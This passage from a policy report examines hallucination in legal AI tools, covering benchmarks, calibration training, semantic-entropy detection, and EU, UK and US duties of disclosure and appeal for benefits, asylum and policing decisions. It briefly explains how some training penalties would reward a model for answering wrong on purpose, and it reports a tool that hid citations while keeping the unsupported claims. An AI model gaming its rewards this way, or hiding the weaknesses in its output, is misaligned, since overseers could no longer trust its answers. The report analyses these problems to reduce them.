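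| Faulty reasoning or misreading, out of hallucinated answers | 28% | 61% | 49% |

Some errors had more than one cause. When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term. In another answer, it presented a rule as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. Westlaw's tool found a relevant case about property in the online game Second Life, but presented a statement by the defendant, which the court was only reporting, as the court's own.

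All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 without documents. But their errors can be harder to spot than an invented case, because the cited case is real. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) describes the same shift from made-up citations to real documents that are out of date or incomplete. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that testers should check whether a source supports the claim for the relevant place and date.

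Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles written by its maker's own lawyers. With this small, trusted collection, it failed to answer most questions completely, and about half of its complete answers were still wrong.

### Newer tests of retrieval

The makers have since replaced or updated these products, so the 2024 rates are out of date, but errors continue. According to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026), in April 2026 an American appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw product.

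The most favourable recent test is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), which put 200 legal questions to three specialist products and ChatGPT. Their accuracy ranged from 78% to 81%. Their overall scores, which also covered sources and presentation, ranged from 74% to 78%, compared with 69% for lawyers working without AI. The lawyers may have lost points for giving shorter answers. Suppliers could withdraw before publication, and some participants were Vals AI's customers.

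A test closer to a benefits office's work gave much worse results. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about US state unemployment benefit law, such as whether a state lets claimants keep their benefits while starting a business. They compared survey tools from Westlaw and Lexis with STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped build.

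| Tool | Accuracy | Share of existing provisions found | Share of "yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |
| STARA, after corrections to the answer key | 92% | 89% | 94% |

Westlaw's tool answered "yes" far too often, and Lexis+ AI missed most of the existing provisions. STARA keeps each statute's structure and adds the definitions and cross-references a provision depends on before a model classifies the provision as relevant or not. This takes far more computing time. The researchers corrected the answer key only where it affected STARA, so STARA's 92% isn't comparable with the commercial tools' scores.

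Some of STARA's remaining errors came from outdated rules that are still printed in the law. One answer described a Michigan formula that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. An office that gives its model the complete, official rulebook could therefore still get an old earnings limit, unless the software also records when each rule applies.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight combinations of search method and model on European data protection law and a national civil code. The best combination, which used GPT-5, made at least one unsupported claim in 20% of its answers on data protection and 8% of those on the civil code. The worst did so in nearly half of its answers on one of the two bodies of law. Only 1.2% to 1.5% of the best combination's individual claims were unsupported.

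The best search method depended on the model. On data protection questions, GPT-5 made unsupported claims in 20% of its answers with a keyword search and 36% with a search by meaning. GPT-4 made them in 31% of its answers with a keyword search and 20% with a search by meaning.

An office can't choose its search software separately from its model. In *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026) trained a search tool on 947 AI policy documents. The training made the tool rank relevant passages higher, but the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 60.5% to 58.0%. When the collection lacked a recent law, the search returned a related older one, and the model sometimes used it to give a confident wrong answer. The model was small, and GPT-5.4 scored 77.7% without any documents, so a stronger model might cope better with poor search results.

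Even a strong model can't use a passage it never receives. *Fishing for Answers* (2025) found that nearly half of the wrong answers about a set of government documents occurred because the search missed the needed passage. The researchers tried returning more passages and searching several times. Neither method would help with the surgeon's letter on page 96 of Lima's file, because the software couldn't read the scan.

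### Training a model to admit doubt

When the search fails, a model should say so instead of guessing. Ordinary training for reasoning models encourages guessing in the same way that most benchmarks do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence as well, and subtract a penalty when the confidence doesn't match the result:

reward = c − (q − c)²

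Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence, so the penalty is the answer's Brier score. If the model's real chance of being right is p, its expected reward is highest, at p², when it states q = p. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right can expect 0.36 points if it states 60% and 0.24 if it states 95%. Because p² rises with p, the model also gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

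Training with some other penalties for misplaced confidence would reward deliberate errors. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points on average. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn zero, which is more.

The researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights on questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, much as the search left out Lima's prescription. The new reward cut the calibration error to 3 percentage points, from 37 with ordinary training, while accuracy was almost the same (62.1% with the new reward and 63.0% with ordinary training). On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 21 points, compared with 46 after ordinary training. An office's cases will also differ from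 the training questions, so its calibration error will probably be closer to 21 points than to 3.

Better calibration doesn't make a model decline to answer. The office has to set a confidence threshold for that, and the threshold also blocks some correct answers. Suppose staff ask a perfectly calibrated model 1,000 questions, and it is 95% confident in 500 answers, 80% confident in 300 and 50% confident in 200.

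| Rule | Questions answered | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 185 | 0 |
| Answer at 60% confidence or more | 800 | 85 | 100 |
| Answer at 90% confidence or more | 500 | 25 | 340 |

The 60% threshold withholds one right answer for each error it prevents. Raising the threshold to 90% prevents another 60 errors but withholds another 240 right answers, or four for each error. This may be worthwhile if staff can look up the missing answers in a few minutes. It is harder to justify for a public chatbot whose users have nowhere else to ask.

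### Comparing repeated answers

An office can also look for signs of guessing without retraining the model. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*, ask a model the same question ten times and measure how much the meaning of its answers varies. A second program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "takes no painkillers" and "uses no pain relief" count as one answer. The researchers then calculate the semantic entropy:

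semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

In the simplest version, p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose five answers state that Lima takes no painkillers, three that she takes codeine and two that she takes paracetamol. The entropy is then about 1.03, which suggests the model is guessing. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that didn't group answers by meaning. The method can raise false alarms. In one example, it flagged a correct answer because some of the repeated answers gave an exact date and others gave only the year.

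Checking longer texts takes more work. For biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split the text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and collected three new answers to each question. At two questions per claim, a summary with 20 claims would need 120 extra answers. The short-answer tests left out the source passages because the models made too few errors to study when they had them. The results are therefore better evidence about answers from memory than about summaries of a file.

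Like asking a model twice, semantic entropy can't detect a falsehood that the model repeats every time. In the example of the old earnings limit, all ten answers would give the same wrong figure about two times in three, and the entropy would then be 0. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't suited to consistent errors learned from training data.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separated errors that a model repeated in all 16 answers from errors that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones, which is about chance or worse. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones. If that pattern holds for current models, semantic entropy will miss a growing share of the errors that remain. The researchers suspect that common misconceptions in the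 training data are one cause of the repeated errors, but they did not test this.

A second model can help catch errors that the first one repeats. When one model repeated an error every time, a model from another company consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. That rate looks lower than the earlier findings on shared errors, partly because it counts only errors that the second model also repeated every time. Tan and colleagues trained a small program to spot errors from a model's internal states. Adding readings from a second model raised the program's AUROC on repeated errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88 on a set of questions it had not trained on. An agency that runs a freely downloadable model could do this, but most commercial suppliers don't give customers access to internal states. For learned falsehoods, *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) suggests filtering unreliable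 training data or checking statements against outside sources, such as the benefits office's rulebook.

### Giving the model a narrower task

A model that rewrites a document can change its meaning, so an office can ask it to find and quote passages instead. Ordinary software can then compare every quotation with the document, letter by letter, and reject any that don't match.

*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) illustrates why a tool that only finds passages, and leaves lawyers to interpret them, may be worth the loss of convenience. Experienced defence lawyers put 100 questions to NotebookLM, an AI tool that answers from documents its users supply. Although it had a small set of relevant briefs to work from, 66% of its answers had problems, such as wrong references or a failure to deal with legal nuance.

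An exact quotation can still mislead. For example, the model could accurately quote a six-year-old form stating that Lima takes no painkillers, which may no longer be true. The office should therefore show the date and author beside each quotation. Quoting also doesn't correct transcription errors or ensure that the model picks the passages that matter.

An office that needs a summary can require a source for every claim, and the software should then remove any claim without one. Westlaw's 2024 tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh, Surani and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and suppressed those to overruled cases. If so, it kept the claims most likely to be false and removed the citations readers needed to check them.

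*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes an approach that points out unsupported claims and also omissions, which links can't reveal. Depositions are transcripts of sworn testimony, so the approach could also suit asylum interviews. But the software has to identify which facts are important enough to mention, and it can get that wrong too.

### Testing every change on the agency's own cases

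An update can make a tool worse. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research on eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Suppliers can also change a product without the customer asking, and the Stanford researchers noticed that Lexis+ AI's answers changed while they were testing it.

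Small changes in how staff use a tool can also affect its accuracy. When Afane and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all 50, it changed 12 of 24 answers, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%. An office should therefore repeat its tests whenever the model, instructions, search settings or document collection changes.

The office needs a fixed set of its own closed cases, not shared with the supplier, for testing each new version of the model. Suppose the old version makes errors in 30 of 300 cases and the new one in 24 of the same 300. Chance could easily explain that difference. The new version has corrected 20 of the old errors but made 14 new ones, and the office should read those 14 cases before switching. If most of them involve claimants who needed an interpreter, the update has shifted errors onto that group.

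The office's own answers need checking as well. Federal lawyers spent months compiling the answer key for the unemployment benefit questions, but Afane and colleagues found that it omitted 135 provisions that STARA had correctly identified. They could establish this because STARA cited the statute behind each answer. The 69 provisions that STARA appeared to miss were harder to investigate because it cited nothing for them. Its keyword filter had excluded some because of their unusual wording, and others were in regulations it had never searched.

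## Legal duties of accuracy, explanation and appeal

Some errors will reach the people an office makes decisions about, however well it tests its tools. To get her payments back, Rosa Lima needs to find out that a language model summarised her file, see the summary, learn how it affected the decision and have the false statements corrected. European, British and American law each help with some of this. But many of the strongest rights apply only when a machine makes the decision alone, and a caseworker decided Lima's case.

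### Finding out that a model was used

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024 and amended in 2026, contains the broadest duty to tell people when AI is used in decisions about them. It applies to authorities that use a "high-risk" AI system to make such decisions or help make them. In the amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), high-risk systems include those that evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and those that help authorities examine asylum claims. The policing list includes tools that profile suspects or evaluate the reliability of evidence, but not tools that draft reports. A European police force could therefore probably use a tool like Draft One without having to tell the people it writes about.

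A supplier can also exempt a listed system that performs only a minor role, such as a "preparatory task", as long as it doesn't profile people. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would narrow this exemption, and adding a human reviewer would not be enough to qualify for it. A tool that points a benefits official to the relevant law may count as preparatory, because it doesn't analyse the particular case, but one that labels the documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" goes beyond a narrow procedural task. Summarising involves a similar judgement about which facts to keep, so a tool like the one used on Lima's file would probably be high-risk. However, the guidelines are only a draft, and the supplier assesses its own system, although it must document its reasoning and register the system.

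None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervision were running late. The amendments came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

| High-risk system for benefits, asylum or policing | When the rules apply |
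|---|---|
| Put into service from 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| Put into service earlier, then significantly redesigned after that date | From the redesign |
| Put into service earlier for a public authority and left unchanged | By 2 August 2030 |

An office that starts using a summariser in November 2027 and never redesigns it could wait until August 2030 before telling claimants about it.

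The AI Act doesn't bind British authorities, and no British statute specifically requires an office to tell people that a model summarised their file. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* quotes a March 2026 opinion by three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, who argue that judge-made law on fair procedure already requires this for asylum seekers. They reason that a wrong decision can have grave consequences, and that asylum seekers are well placed to spot mistakes in summaries of their own interviews. They conclude that the Home Office's failure to tell them is "likely to be unlawful".

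The Home Office has said that it won't tell applicants when officials use AI tools on their cases, according to Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment*. It argues that the tools only assist officials. This argument has some force, because officials have long relied on colleagues' notes without telling applicants. The legal opinion against the practice is also one side's argument, commissioned by a group that campaigns against the tools, and no court appears to have ruled on the question. But British courts have often held that people must know the gist of the case against them. If a false sentence in a summary counts against a claimant, that principle supports showing her the sentence, whether a person or a model wrote it.

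Two US states require police to disclose AI use in their reports. Utah's law, in force since May 2025, requires a disclaimer on any report written wholly or partly with generative AI, and the officer must certify that they checked it for accuracy. *California SB 524*, in force since January 2026, requires the report to name every AI program used and state that AI wrote all or part of it, and the officer must sign to verify that the facts are true. Utah's law came first, although Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* calls California the first state to require disclosure. The article also says California's notice must appear on every page, but the law lets agencies put it in the body of the text instead.

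Rules from 2024 required American federal agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision, such as a refusal of benefits. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which directs how federal agencies use AI, replaced those rules with new ones that leave out this requirement.

### Seeing what the model wrote

People in the EU and the UK can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this right covers the facts about an applicant in an immigration official's internal memo, but not the official's legal analysis. By the same reasoning, the right should cover a sentence such as "Lima takes no painkillers", but Lima would have to ask while the office still had the summary. British law also lets the Home Office withhold data if releasing it would be likely to prejudice immigration control.

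The barristers' opinion argues that fairness requires the Home Office to give asylum seekers the summaries without their having to ask. The Home Office has not disclosed its instructions to the model and, according to Open Rights Group, refused a freedom of information request for them. The instructions matter because a model told to list inconsistencies, for example, could produce a very different summary from one told to set out the claim.

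The AI Act will require authorities to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but an appeal can easily take longer. The Act doesn't expressly require the logs to contain the text that the model generated.

In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors have a constitutional duty to give the defence evidence that suggests the defendant may be innocent or deserves a lighter sentence. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, asks whether this duty covers the first draft of an AI-written report, and perhaps also the maker's instructions to the model and the model's error rates. He warns that if a court finds that prosecutors disclosed too little, it could dismiss charges, and people already convicted could challenge their convictions.

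California's law requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on. But the law doesn't itself require police to give the draft to the defence, and it sets no penalty for deleting it.

Its definition of AI is also narrow. It covers systems that draft reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, such as Draft One. It may not cover an officer pasting typed notes into Copilot, or documents other than police reports, such as the victim's statement in *R v Gibson*.

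Guilty pleas limit these protections further. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that, before a defendant pleads guilty, prosecutors need not disclose material that could undermine a witness's credibility. A draft showing that the officer accepted an invented detail could be such material. Nearly all American convictions come from guilty pleas, so many defendants may have to decide whether to plead guilty without seeing the draft.

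### Getting reasons when a person makes the decision

European data protection law gives its strongest rights to people affected by decisions "based solely on automated processing". Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits such decisions if they have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that legislation authorises. These exceptions come with safeguards, which commonly include human review and a chance to contest the decision. The person affected can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

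Two rulings by the Court of Justice strengthened these rights. The first, from December 2023, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, she would have had no effective way to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision and the lender might not know how the score worked.

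The second ruling, from February 2025, concerned a mobile phone company that refused an Austrian a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain which personal data it used and how, in terms the person can understand. A complex formula isn't enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which has to weigh the competing interests.

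Running the file through the language model again with one fact changed might provide a comparable explanation. If the benefits office added the missing prescription and the sentence about painkillers disappeared, Lima would know what had caused the error. The test would not show whether her caseworker would have decided differently without that sentence.

Lima may not be entitled to such an explanation. SCHUFA's score pointed towards an outcome, so a court could check how often lenders followed it. A summary may contain no recommendation, and two caseworkers could read the same one and reach opposite decisions. A court might still accept that a caseworker "draws strongly" on a summary if she reads nothing else, but the SCHUFA ruling doesn't resolve that question.

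An agency can avoid rules that cover only decisions made by machine by having an official make the final decision, even if nearly everything she knows about the case comes from a model. The remedy these rules offer, human review, also wouldn't help much in Lima's case. A caseworker has already reviewed it, and a second one who read the same summary could make the same mistake.

In February 2026, the UK relaxed its version of these rules under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, allowing organisations to make significant decisions entirely by machine in more circumstances. They must tell the person about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain on decisions that use sensitive information such as health, religion and political opinions, which most disability and asylum files contain.

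A decision counts as solely automated under British law if it has no "meaningful human involvement". This could include a refusal that an official approves after reading only the draft. It probably wouldn't include a decision by a caseworker who thinks carefully but relies on a faulty summary, because she is still meaningfully involved.

The AI Act closes part of the gap in the EU. Under Article 86, someone seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even when an official is involved. But the office can explain only what it knows, so if the model's output left out a surgeon's letter and the caseworker missed it too, for example, the explanation won't mention it.

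It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The 2026 amendments didn't postpone it, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. An office that received a request before then could argue that it had no high-risk system to explain.

Under American law, an agency must have adequate reasons for a decision, whatever tools it used. The Administrative Procedure Act allows a federal court to overturn an "arbitrary and capricious" decision, including one that ignores an important part of the problem or contradicts the evidence. In The Regulatory Review, Coglianese applies this standard to an answer from ChatGPT, which recommended cutting the American ozone limit from 70 to 60 parts per billion and gave plausible reasons. He concludes that the Environmental Protection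 Agency could not lawfully rely on that answer alone, because the agency would have to examine the health evidence and compare alternative limits itself.

He argues that courts should accept an agency's use of AI if the agency shows that the tool performs a repeatable task reliably. Ozone limits are one-off policy choices, so nobody can test a model's answers about them by counting how often they are right. Summarising benefits files is a repeatable task, so an agency could measure the tool's errors, and it would have a weak defence if it hadn't tried.

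Coglianese writes mainly about regulations. In many individual benefit cases, courts ask instead whether "substantial evidence" supports the decision. A model's sentence about Lima's painkillers isn't evidence, but her lawyer would have to notice that nothing in the file supports it. Federal standards generally don't govern decisions by state agencies, which have their own procedural laws.

### Having the error corrected

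The GDPR and its British counterpart require organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. People can also have incomplete data completed. Lima could use these rights to have the sentence about painkillers corrected and perhaps to have the planned operation added to the summary.

People can use them against immigration authorities too. In March 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that Hungary's asylum authority had to correct a register entry that listed a transgender refugee as female, and could not demand proof of surgery. But correcting a record doesn't reverse a decision based on it, and officials may argue that a disputed statement is a matter of judgement. Lima would still need the benefits office or an appeal body to reconsider her case.

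An appeal can correct a factual error even if the claimant never learns that a model caused it. If Lima tells a tribunal that she can't walk to the shop, and it believes her, the summary no longer affects the outcome. When British law gives no full appeal on the facts, a court can still set aside a decision if a mistake of fact made the decision unfair. Under a 2004 Court of Appeal ruling in an asylum case, the fact must be uncontentious and objectively verifiable, the person challenging the decision must not be responsible for the mistake, and the mistake must have mattered to the decision. The old earnings limit would fit this test well, but how far Lima can walk would not, because doctors might disagree about it.

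American constitutional law governs how much an agency must do before it takes a benefit away. The leading case, *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), resembles Lima's. The government stopped George Eldridge's disability benefit after reviewing his medical file, and he argued that it should have given him a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed three things:

- how much the person stands to lose
- the risk of a wrongful loss under the current procedure, and how much a further safeguard would reduce it
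- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

Suppose showing claimants their summaries before a decision costs $10 per review and prevents one wrongful cut in every 200 reviews. Preventing each wrongful cut would then cost $2,000, which seems reasonable if the claimant would otherwise go months without their main income. Courts don't calculate this precisely, but the example shows why an agency's error rate is legally relevant. An agency that has never measured its error rate can't say how much a safeguard would help.

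Eldridge lost. The court considered the risk of error low, partly because such decisions relied mostly on "routine, standard, and unbiased" reports by medical specialists. Claimants could also see their files and respond before the payments stopped. An AI summary with an unknown error rate would weaken the first reason, and keeping the summary secret would weaken the second. The court also had to choose a denominator for the reversal rate. Officials had reversed 58.6% of the decisions that claimants took to the later stages of appeal but, by another measure, only 3.3% of all decisions.

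The federal rules of April 2025 set further requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to start testing such tools before use, monitoring them and, where appropriate, offering human review and an appeal. An agency could argue that an AI summary is only background, not a principal basis for the decision. The rules don't bind state benefit offices or local police.

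Correcting one file doesn't stop the tool from making the same mistake in the next one. The AI Act addresses this through its duties on suppliers, which will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. Suppliers must use training data that suits the system's purpose and reflects the people the system will be used on, and they must make the data as accurate and complete as they can. They must also achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions, but the Act sets no maximum error rate.

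The data requirement suits a system trained on a few thousand labelled benefit files. It is harder to apply to a summariser built on a general-purpose model, because the summariser's supplier didn't collect the web pages that contain Lima's old earnings limit. The Act requires the supplier to have a written agreement with the model's developer covering the information and help the supplier needs to comply. But even a cooperative developer could seldom confirm that billions of pages are free of errors, so testing the finished tool would probably reveal more.

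Authorities will have to assign human oversight to reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Suppliers must design the system so that reviewers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and reject its output. The Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. An authority could train its staff and write a good procedure without ever testing that procedure with planted errors.

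British law may require an office to investigate more before it uses a tool at all. The barristers rely on the Tameside duty, named after a 1976 case about schools, which requires decision-makers to take reasonable steps to inform themselves. They argue that the Home Office could breach this duty by failing to assess the tools' accuracy, their effect on decisions, the risk of discrimination and whether other methods could save as much time. They also object that the Home Office has published no equality impact assessment. The Home Office can point to its pilots and continuing checks, so a court would have to decide whether these were reasonable, which is easier to show than that they were good.

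### Prohibition, wider use or disclosure

The EU's AI Act already bans a few uses, including, since February 2025, systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling. Stanley, of the American Civil Liberties Union, would also ban AI-drafted police reports. He argues that an officer's memory and the body-camera footage are separate sources of evidence, and that a report generated from the footage leaves only the footage and a summary of it. Writing down the reasons for a search also reminds officers of the legal limits on their power, and they lose that reminder if software writes the first draft.

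This argument doesn't depend on current error rates, so it would still apply if models improved. But a ban would rule out uses that might improve reports, and officers could still use a chatbot without permission, as staff at West Midlands Police did. Stanley suggests a compromise in which officers dictate their own account and software transcribes and tidies it, with the audio kept. That would save typing and preserve the officer's memory of events. For asylum claims, Open Rights Group would rather the money went to training and more caseworkers, which would avoid the tools' errors but not the errors that officials already make.

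Supporters of wider use point to the harm done by slow and inconsistent human decisions. Someone who waits a year for a correct decision can be left without income or unable to work in the meantime. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) notes that proponents of AI-drafted police reports emphasise that they could save time. A single tool can also apply the same instructions to every file, while two caseworkers may treat similar claimants differently.

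Coglianese goes furthest, arguing that an agency's deliberate refusal to use a tool proven to outperform people would almost certainly be arbitrary. But few agencies have such proof for language models, and neither the Home Office's pilots nor the Manchester police trial provided it. Similarly, a tool's consistency is valuable only if the tool is usually right.

California allows police to use AI to draft reports but requires them to disclose it and keep the drafts. In a California State Senate press release, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association supports the law because, too often, "police narratives become the default truth." Disclosure is much less burdensome than a ban and doesn't require lawmakers to predict how good the models will become. But it leaves defendants and their lawyers to find errors, and they may have little time. If most reports eventually carry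 the same notice, they will learn very little from the notice alone.

The retained drafts are more useful than the notice because an auditor could measure the software's accuracy by comparing them with the signed reports and the footage. California's law requires agencies to keep the drafts and identify the footage, but it doesn't require anyone to compare them.
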